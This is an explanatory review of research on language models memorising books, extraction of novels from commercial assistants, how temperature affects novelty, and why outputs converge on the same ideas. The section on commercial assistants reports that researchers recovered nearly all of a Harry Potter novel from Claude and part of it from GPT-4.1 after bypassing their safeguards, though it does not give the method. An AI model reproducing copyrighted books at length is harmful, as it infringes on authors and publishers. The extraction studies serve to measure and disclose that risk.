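A model can memorise almost all of a book even when it has memorised very little of the collection the book came from. Llama's training data included Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. In *Harry Potter*, 43% of the text was in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time, compared with 0.12% in *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from the same collection.

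A book's presence in the training data doesn't determine how much of it a model memorises. Pythia-12B's training data also included Books3, yet only 0.08% of *Harry Potter* met the same standard for memorisation. Larger models generally memorised more, and newer versions of Llama memorised more than older ones of similar size. Even models that memorised little else of the book had memorised passages that many websites quote.

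This test supplies 50 tokens of the real book for every 50 it tries to recover, so a high score does not show that someone could obtain the book from the model. To check, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let beam search continue from its own output. With a small adjustment to keep it going after each chapter, the model produced nearly the entire novel. Its word-by-word similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They present this as an extreme case and had no reason to expect the same result for most of the books they tested.

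### Near copies and good guesses

Exact matching can miss obvious copying. A 100-token passage contains 51 overlapping sequences of 50 tokens. If a model copies the passage but changes the fiftieth token, 50 of those 51 sequences no longer match the original, although any reader would recognise the text.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts both exact copies and near copies, which differ from the original by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens out of 50. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of producing either the exact text or a near copy. Greedy decoding returned a near copy, so the standard test, which requires greedy decoding to return the exact text,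 would have classed the passage as not extracted.

They then tested 10,000 training passages from Wikipedia on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. The table gives the share of passages that each method identified as extractable.

| Method | Exact text only | Up to five token changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

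The broadest method finds about four times as much copying as the narrowest, and it may still miss some cases. Even this method puts more than 97% of the passages below the threshold. Near copies typically differed from the original in details such as spelling, punctuation and the spacing around a dash. The number of passages that only near matching could detect also grew with model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, it rose from 76 in Llama 2 7B to 1,606 in Llama 2 70B.

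Counting short matches can overstate memorisation, because a model can complete a predictable phrase that it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 from articles written after its training ended. Using greedy decoding, the model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been good guessing. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the later passages was text that the model had probably seen.

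Similarly, 7% of Pythia-12B's ten-token sequences occurred in the training data, but some of these were presumably stock phrases that any fluent writer might use. The corresponding figure for the human text, 2%, gives a rough idea of how many.

A comparison with unseen text can also reveal memorised passages that a model would almost never output. Cooper and colleagues compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book of his, published after Llama 3.1 70B's training data ended. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage of the later book's own prose. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. However, only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would produce word for word within 100,000 attempts with 95% confidence. Including near copies raised that share to 18.7%. The highest threshold among the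 books they tested was a probability of 10⁻²¹. A program making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to produce a passage of that probability with the same confidence.

### Books from commercial assistants

Companies that sell access to their models do not usually publish the training data or show users the token probabilities, but researchers can still prompt an assistant and compare its output with a known book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models this way in August and September 2025. All four now have newer successors. The tests covered 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily.

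To count near-verbatim text, Ahmed and colleagues looked for runs of words that appeared in the same order in the output and the book. They joined runs separated by only a few words, then discarded every block with fewer than 100 matching words. The results for the first *Harry Potter* novel were as follows.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
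| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The figures in the table are not directly comparable, because the settings differed between models, and Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more of the book than the 4% recovered. The researchers also extracted more than 94% of three other books from Claude, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

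### From copied text to derivative text

To recover a novel, the researchers picked famous books, supplied the opening words and kept asking for more. In the Claude run, they asked for a continuation 480 times. People don't do this when they ask a model for something like a letter of complaint, so a recovered novel doesn't show that the rest of a model's output is probably copied too. When Pythia-12B wrote without a prompt, a search that would have found any exact copy showed that 99% of its 100-token sequences were new.

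That result can't be applied directly to today's assistants, because Pythia's models are base models and even the largest is small by current standards. Larger models would probably copy more. Post-training might also increase copying, if it concentrates probability as a lower temperature does. Carefully removing duplicates from the training data would reduce copying. Without access to a commercial model's training data, outsiders cannot count how much of its output is copied.

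A model can reuse a book's ideas without copying its wording. When GPT-4.1 was tested on George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, none of its output contained a long enough match to count as copied, so the recovered share was 0%. Yet it retold a scene in which Ser Waymar faces creatures called the Others in a dark wood, with the same characters and much the same events. Ahmed and colleagues noticed similar borrowing of plots, themes and names in all four models, but they only read samples and did not measure how common it was.

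Merrill and colleagues suggest that a text's meaning can be no more novel than its wording, since a repeated sentence usually repeats its idea. An old sentence can occasionally make a new point in a new setting, but the limit seems sound as a rule of thumb. N-gram novelty is therefore more useful for detecting derivative text than for confirming that a text is original.

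## Does a higher temperature make the output more novel?

A higher temperature makes the output more novel, up to a point. It moves a model's wording away from its training data, as Merrill and colleagues found with Pythia. It has much less effect on the novelty of the ideas, and above a certain temperature, which differs between models and tasks, most of what it adds is nonsense.

People often call temperature the "creativity parameter", and the idea also appears in research papers. *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks* (2025), which concerns configuration code, states that temperature influences the "randomness and creativity" of a model's output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) repeats the claim that a temperature of 1 gives more creative text than 0, although its own measurements showed no systematic effect of temperature on style.

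Psychologists usually call something creative only if it is new and also useful or fitting. Randomness can easily make text new, so a fair test of whether a higher temperature makes output more creative has to measure both qualities.

### One prompt at seven temperatures

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the claim directly in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). They prompted Llama 2-Chat 70B with "Write a story" and generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2.0, using a top-k of 50 to keep the text readable. They then compared these stories with the one produced by greedy decoding.

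The researchers first compared the stories by computer. Even at a temperature of 0.334, the wording differed considerably from the greedy story's, and raising the temperature above 1 added little further difference. To compare meanings, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. By this measure, the stories were slightly further from the greedy story at higher temperatures, but the ranges of distances at different temperatures largely overlapped.

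Peeperkorn and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature does not give access to new regions of meaning and only makes it more likely that a model will reach the unusual ones in a limited number of attempts. This fits how temperature works. Changing it does not alter how tokens rank by probability, so the top-k cut-off allowed the same stories at 0.334 as at 2.0, though some were perhaps extremely unlikely at the lower setting.

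Then 36 people judged 31 of the stories, five from each temperature except 0.001, where the model produced only one story besides the greedy one. Each person read the greedy story and rated five others on five-point scales. They rated each story's novelty and typicality in comparison with the greedy one. They also rated how hard the story was to follow and its cohesion, meaning how well the sentences and events fit together.

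| Rating | Change when temperature rises by 1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.308 | 0.138 |
| Typicality | −0.095 | 0.118 |
| Cohesion | −0.181 | 0.112 |
| Difficulty of following the story | +0.240 | 0.122 |

Only the changes in novelty and difficulty were statistically significant, and the change in difficulty was barely so. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest raised the expected novelty rating by about 0.6 points, roughly half the standard deviation of the ratings. The paper describes the relation with novelty as weak and the relation with coherence as moderate, but the statistic behind "moderate" also includes differences between the participants. Both effects are small when judged by their slopes.

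This is useful evidence against the strong claim, but it comes from one prompt and one old model. The judges were not experts, and they agreed only modestly about novelty. The cut-off also removed the unlikely tokens that a high temperature would have let in. Most importantly, the judges compared each story with the model's own greedy story. A close copy of a published story could have received the highest novelty rating, so the ratings measure something closer to output variance than to novelty relative to the training data.

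### Scoring originality and quality together

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, did compare outputs with the training data. Their measure combines n-gram novelty, which they call originality, with a quality score between 0 and 1:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

This is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which is low if either one is low. Gibberish with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

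They applied the measure to OLMo-7B, a base model with public training data, using 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry on request, and solving a practical problem with an odd set of household objects. GPT-4o graded the quality, and its grades correlated moderately well with human grades (0.53 to 0.62). The results below use five-token sequences.

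| Temperature | Story originality | Story quality | Story novelty | Poetry novelty | Problem-solving novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.743 | 0.403 | 0.130 | 0.394 |
| 0.75 | 0.321 | 0.786 | 0.437 | 0.176 | 0.435 |
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.477 | 0.258 | 0.434 |
| 1.5 | 0.478 | 0.564 | 0.459 | 0.330 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.284 | 0.302 | 0.327 | 0.370 |

(Each novelty figure averages the scores of individual outputs, so it differs slightly from what the formula gives for the averages.)

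Padmakumar and colleagues found that novelty rises with temperature, peaks, and then falls as quality fails. They call the effect U-shaped, though the curve is an inverted U. The temperature at the peak depends on the task and the length of the sequences, so even for a single model, no one temperature gives the most novel output. With four-token sequences, novelty in stories peaked at a temperature of 1.5 instead of 1, and the score for poetry was still rising at 2.

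The paper attributes the initial rise to originality, but its figures show that quality contributed too. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.75 barely changed the poetry's originality (0.355 to 0.352) but raised its quality from 0.237 to 0.368, so a low temperature can evidently produce bad text as well as familiar text.

Temperature also mattered less than the choice of model. At a temperature of 1, OLMo-7B-Instruct, the assistant version, scored 0.547 for stories, 0.594 for poetry and 0.560 for problem-solving. The base model didn't reach any of these scores at any temperature.

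### Why novelty rises and then falls

A single word choice is enough to produce a curve like this. Suppose that a stock word has a score of 6, one apt but unusual word has a score of 2, and 1,000 words that would make no sense have a score of −6 each. The softmax formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Stock word | Apt, unusual word | Any nonsense word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | almost 0% |
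| 1 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 71.2% | 4.9% | 23.9% |
| 2 | 27.7% | 3.7% | 68.6% |

Raising the temperature first makes the apt word more likely, because probability moves away from the stock word. Raising it further makes the apt word less likely, because probability spreads across the many nonsense words, though each of them is still far less likely than the apt word. Temperature acts only on the scores, so it can't favour a word for being apt.

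In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) measured something similar by running 500 creative prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At the two lower temperatures, about one token typically held 95% of the probability. At 1.5, reaching 95% took about 131 tokens. Roughly 13 percentage points of probability had also moved outside the group of tokens that held the top 90% before the temperature was applied, which amounts to about 13 extra implausible tokens in every 100 sampled.

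A cut-off makes nonsense less likely at high temperatures. In the example above, a top-k of 50 at temperature 2 gives the stock word a probability of 80%, the apt word 11% and nonsense 9%. The apt word's probability is higher than in any row of the table. The use of a cut-off may be why people could still follow the Llama 2 stories at a temperature of 2.0.

### Ideas from newer models

Temperature has little effect on the meaning of a model's output, and the clearest measure of this comes from *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026). The researchers asked people and GPT-4o for fitness product ideas, ten per session, and sorted 990 ideas from each group by health goal, psychological need and product form. Sorting by these categories avoids a weakness of embeddings, which can treat two different ideas as alike because their wording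 is similar.

| Source | Categories used (of 28) | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 209 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 1.0 | 22 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 1.5 | 23 | 97 |

Raising the temperature narrowed the 120-combination gap between the model and people by only 8. At a temperature of 2.0, the text was often too garbled to sort. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model with no temperature setting, produced just 68 combinations, so the gap is not confined to older models. Changing the prompt helped much more than changing the temperature.

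*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tracked how people and three models moved from one meaning to the next, and found that raising the temperature did not steadily make the models more human-like. At every temperature, GPT-4o's answers stayed closer to their average meaning than people's did to theirs. On a measure of how predictable each step was, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to people at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.90. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o matched people best at 0, but also matched them at some scattered higher temperatures.

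The same temperature can also produce very different amounts of variance in different models. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models responded to cue words with associations. At a temperature of 2, Mistral scored 33.8 on the paper's measure of variability, Llama 27.5 and Qwen only 2.6, while people scored 38.4. Presumably Qwen's most likely answers were so much more probable than the alternatives that even this temperature rarely changed them. Higher temperatures generally made the associations less typical of human ones, so a model's answers could become about as varied as people's while resembling them less.

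### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists have short tests for divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker lists words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. A program scores the list by the average distance between the words' embeddings, so the test measures spread within one answer rather than between repeated answers.

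In *Probing the Creativity of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) gave the task to several models. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 improved every model's score except GPT-4's. With greedy decoding, GPT-4 scored 89.1, higher than 96.1% of people. It had apparently learned to pick unrelated words without relying on randomness, so a higher temperature helped little.

They also tested a program that drew nouns at random from WordNet, a dictionary database. It scored higher than most of the people and models. The program could not even write a sentence, so a high score on this test isn't by itself a sign of originality. If a model's score improves at a higher temperature, its output might just have become more like the random program's.

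*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) later extended the test to higher temperatures. The ranking of models hardly changed across 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93, so temperature accounts for little of the difference between good and bad scorers on this task.

### What expert readers think of new wording

A word sequence can be new because nobody would want to write it, so counting unseen sequences has the same weakness as the random nouns. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined how often that happens in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They paid 26 professional writers to read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 passages on the same subjects by two OLMo models. A smaller follow-up added GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers made 8,618 judgements of individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it made sense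 on its own, fitted its context and struck the reader as novel.

Saakyan and colleagues scored n-gram novelty by how improbable an expression was, given the word sequences in the OLMo training data. An increase of one standard deviation in this score roughly doubled the odds that an expression was judged creative. But about 91% of the judgements on the highest-scoring quarter of expressions were that they were not creative. This share is high partly because the writers judging the selected expressions found only 7% of them novel, but it still rules out using n-gram novelty as a stand-in for creativity.

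The measure also misses some good writing. About a quarter of the expressions that a writer judged creative had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses plain words to show a narrator's emotional distance. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", by contrast, had very high n-gram novelty but didn't work in its passage.

In the OLMo passages, the more unusual an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context, but this was not true of the human fiction. The effect was stronger in the larger and newer of the two OLMo models. In the follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 seemed to show the same pattern, but with only five passages from each, the result was not significant. Saakyan and colleagues did not vary the temperature, so this is indirect evidence about its effect. The results suggest that published authors depart from common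 phrasing for a reason more often than these models do.

When Saakyan and colleagues gave leading models the writers' task, the models were much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit than at finding novel ones. GPT-4o's grades in the OLMo-7B experiment may therefore understate the harm that high temperatures did.

### Variance needs a filter

Variance helps produce novelty when someone or something can tell the good results from the bad. In the word-choice example, 20 draws at temperature 1 have a 30% chance of including the apt word at least once. At 1.5 the chance rises to 64%, but about five of the 20 draws will be nonsense. At 2 it falls to 53%, with about 14 nonsense draws. A reader who can recognise the apt word gains a lot from moving from 1 to 1.5. At 1.5, a user who takes the first answer has only a 5% chance of getting the apt word and a 24% chance of getting nonsense. In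 a long text, such errors accumulate.

In chemistry, software can do part of the filtering, because it can check whether a string of symbols describes a possible molecule. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), the variety of LLaMA3-8B's molecules increased steadily as the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.5. The share that were valid and the share that met the task's requirement both held fairly steady at moderate temperatures, then dropped noticeably at 1.25 and 1.5. Software can discard the strings that fail the check, but at those two temperatures the model has to generate more candidates for each one that passes.

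## Why do random samples so often say the same thing?

Random samples often express the same idea because a model can put most of its probability on one idea while spreading that probability over many wordings. When users ask for a metaphor about time, assistants usually answer that time is a river, with slightly different wording on each run. The tendency of samples from one or more models to express the same few ideas is called *output homogeneity*. Researchers dispute how strong it is and what would reduce it. The best evidence suggests that many common answers emerge while a model learns to predict text, and that post-training makes them much more dominant.

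### One idea in many wordings

The probability of an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 80% of its answers and to each of ten other things in 2%, with 1,000 equally likely wordings for every comparison. Two answers will share an idea about 64% of the time, but they will match word for word less than 0.1% of the time. The entropy of the answers has two corresponding parts:

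entropy of the text = entropy of the idea + entropy of the wording, given the idea

In this example, the idea contributes about 1.4 bits and the wording about 10, so a count of distinct texts almost entirely measures variation in wording.

A model often settles the idea within a few tokens. In "Time is a river that carries us", the fourth word fixes the comparison, and the later draws only vary the sentence around it. The *branching factor* measures how much choice a model has per token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the entropy averaged over the length of the text. With entropy in bits, this is:

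branching factor = 2^(total entropy / number of tokens)

A branching factor of 3 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Even a factor of 1.2 allows about 80 million (1.2¹⁰⁰) equally likely texts of 100 tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) estimates the factor from sampled texts to compare base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment*, post-training concentrates probability sharply near the start of an answer. Concentration there would fix the idea but still leave room for different wordings.

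*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety in wording and meaning separately in stories by OLMo 3 7B. From the base model to the final reasoning version, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories written for the same prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring vocabulary alone would have suggested that post-training made the stories more diverse.

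### Two measures of sameness

Most studies compare answers by their embeddings. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two answers' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the answers have little in common. *Mean pairwise similarity* is the average over every pair of answers to a prompt (1,225 pairs for fifty answers).

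The *effective number of ideas* requires someone, or a program, to sort the answers by idea first. If idea i accounts for a share pᵢ of the answers, the number is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

effective number = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Four equally common ideas have an effective number of 4. The river example has eleven ideas but an effective number of only 2.6, because ten of them are rare. A result near 2 could mean two equally common ideas or one dominant idea with many rare ones, so it helps to also know the most common idea's share.

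Researchers can compute mean pairwise similarity without deciding what counts as one idea. However, two answers can have similar embeddings just because they share a topic, format and style, and the main dispute about homogeneity centres on this weakness.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its reanalysis

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. For 79% of model-request combinations, the average similarity between pairs of answers was above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

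Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to such similar text could make people's thinking more uniform.

Their best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

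In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and obtained 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 open-weight models. These 43 were part of the original study but were not the 25 used for the map. They used Claude Fable 5, a language model, to label what each answer compared time to.

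| Comparison | Share of 750 new answers | Share of 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

(An answer can contain several comparisons, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.)

Both sets have one dominant idea and a long tail of rarer ones, with no second main cluster. The two-dimensional map was unreliable, because in the new data such a map captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings.

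The long tail contains less variety than it seems to. In 132 of the new answers, the model listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the effective number of comparisons fell from 6.2 to 1.9. The reanalysis therefore corrects the description of this example but confirms that the answers are heavily concentrated. The example is also unusually favourable to the original claim, because time had the most similar answers within each model of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

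Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the 0.8 threshold matters more because it affects the whole study. Answers to unrelated requests are bound to differ, so they make a weak comparison. A version of the original paper describes them as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river and a thief. Their median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Two answers can therefore pass the threshold without sharing an idea.

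Some of the effect remained under this stricter test. In one of the original experiments, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline could even be too strict, since it consists of model answers and would include any style the models share.

Neither study compares the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people given the same request might converge on it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but did not use it as a baseline, because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

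### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) includes a human comparison. The first version, with data from July 2026, covered 44 models. The October version covers 105 models and 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", that each ask for a one-word reply. Parikh ran each prompt up to eight times per model and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings, so similarity of style could not affect the result.

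In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. For example, "oak" made up 95% of the trees, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. The median share for the top answer in a category was 58%. When the prompt allowed any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with published records of the first examples American students gave. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named an oak first. The comparison is inexact because the students were listing as many examples as they could, in about 2004, but this difference in procedure seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

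The models were not just choosing the most common words either. In only 14 of the 96 categories, the top answer was also the one used most often in general text. If the models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged a 12% share, but it averaged 63%.

Asking several assistants adds less variety than a user might expect, because models that don't give the most common answer mostly give the same second one. For example, when the answer was a condiment other than ketchup, the most common choice, it was mustard 91% of the time.

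Models differ in how conventional their answers are. Parikh scored each model by the average of −log₂ p, where p is the estimated probability of its answer among all the other models' answers. Lower scores mean more conventional answers. Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Phi-4's answers included some words that did not fit the category.

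### Where in training the convergence begins

Developers often follow instruction tuning (training on example answers) and preference training (training on preferences between answers) with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, for instance by passing an automated check. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured mean pairwise similarity after each stage, using the 100 requests from the Hivemind study. It tested OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, an openly documented family of assistants built on Llama 3.1.

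| Model | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after instruction tuning, before any training on preferences. The OLMo figures support this. The Tulu figures are more ambiguous, because both models' similarity scores rose by about 0.09 during preference training. The smaller model's score of 0.706 is also close to the score Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, using the same embedding model and requests from the same collection. So the similarity at that stage might reflect little more than a shared topic and format.

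In a more direct follow-up experiment, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which covered the five topics they later tested. The model still had preferred comparisons. On average, the most common one for a topic appeared in 39% of its answers. Adding one training example per topic that used this comparison raised its share to 69%.

A single implausible example had no such effect. After training on one copy of "time is a sandwich", the model still compared time to a river. It adopted the sandwich comparison only when the training data contained the example five to seven times.

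Fortier and colleagues infer that instruction tuning can amplify existing convergence but cannot create it. That seems too strong, since seven copies are less than 1% of a training set of about 1,000 examples. A safer reading is that a new idea needs more repetition than one the model already produces often.

The base models provide better evidence that the preferences exist before post-training. Given "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the base Llama model produced varied continuations, comparing time to things like a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, 87% of its continuations compared time to a river. The weights were the same in both tests, so the base model must already have contained the preference.

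In a related test, a prompt that began with well-known metaphors led the model to write about a river 82% of the time, compared with 27% for a prompt with less conventional metaphors. This suggests that a base model has learned many ways of writing and that the prompt determines which one it uses. Post-training may then make a helpful, conventional assistant the default.

The one-word census fits this account. Parikh found that in 68% of categories, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B already ranked the overall top answer first among the most common answers. Instruction tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the top answer's share of the model's output from 23% to 54%. The average entropy of its answers fell from 3.19 to 1.35 bits, which is like going from nine equally likely answers to between two and three. Part of this drop occurred because the base model often failed to answer the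 question. Later training stages changed little.

"Serendipity" is a partial exception. The base model never produced it in 199 valid attempts, but it was the top answer after instruction tuning, at 14%. Its share then fell to 2% by the end of training, so later stages don't always strengthen an early preference.

How much variety remains depends on the training data as well as the training stage. Karouzos and colleagues used 15 tasks to compare three ways of post-training the same OLMo 3 7B base model. The table shows changes in the diversity of meaning as percentages of the base model's diversity.

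| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93 |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by just two other models, while the Instruct version had more varied sources. That probably explains why Think's outputs lost more variety at first, though the comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from Think's instruction-tuned weights. In the end, both kept about the same amount of variety.

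Some of the lost diversity was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but less than 10% on one coding test. Post-training also improved quality. A language model judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time.

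The loss is more clearly a drawback on tasks that call for unpredictability. West and Potts (2025), cited by Fortier and colleagues, found that base models did better than post-trained ones on such tasks.

Developers' choices after the base stage can also reverse the effect. In the census, one model built on the DeepSeek V3 base scored a fairly conventional 1.61 bits. Another, which had received continued training and a new form of reinforcement learning, scored 3.23 bits, the third most unusual of the 105 models.

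### How rewards can narrow the answers

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. If average reward were the only goal, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new probabilities and the old ones. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the probabilities that best balance the two:

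new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose half of a model's metaphors are about rivers, and that these earn a reward of 1.0 while the others earn 0.8. The share of river metaphors rises to 88% with β at 0.1, and to 98% with β at 0.05. If the rewards are equal, the share stays at 50%.

A small difference in reward between two answers can therefore remove most of the variety, even if readers would like both equally. Jiang and colleagues found evidence that such differences occur. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, the programs that often supply the reward in training. The scores matched the ratings less closely for answers that people considered about equally good.

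Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it does, because the formula never reduces a positive probability to zero. That is true, but an answer can still become so unlikely that no user will ever see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward. According to Parikh's summary, GX-Chen and colleagues show that in common settings the target distribution has a single peak even with a KL penalty.

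The direction of the divergence matters too. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that standard methods use the reverse form, which favours concentrating on a few outcomes. If a model stops giving answers that used to have a tenth of the probability and scales up the rest in proportion, the reverse divergence is only 0.15 bits. The forward divergence would be infinite, but the forward form is hard to use because training would need samples from the ideal distribution.

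These arguments explain how rewards can narrow a model's answers, but not the largest losses of diversity in the OLMo experiments, which came during instruction tuning, a stage that uses no reward. The version that received only reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, kept 93% of its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the early loss: instruction tuning trains the model to match its examples, so a narrow set of examples produces a narrow set of answers.

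### Can a prompt bring back variety?

The Hivemind study tested one remedy that needs no retraining, sampling with a min-p cut-off at a temperature of 2. Most pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. One version of the paper concludes that the problem needs to be solved in training, while another more cautiously treats training as one part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence against others, especially since their earlier reanalysis had found no sign that min-p increases diversity.

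Researchers tested five rewordings of a metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models. They measured variety by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. The most effective rewording, which described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, raised effective rank from 17 to 29 within a single model and from 44 to 120 when all the models were pooled.

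The gain in the variety of ideas was less certain. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers that the model could not classify also roughly doubled, and the researchers did not test whether the quality of the answers declined.

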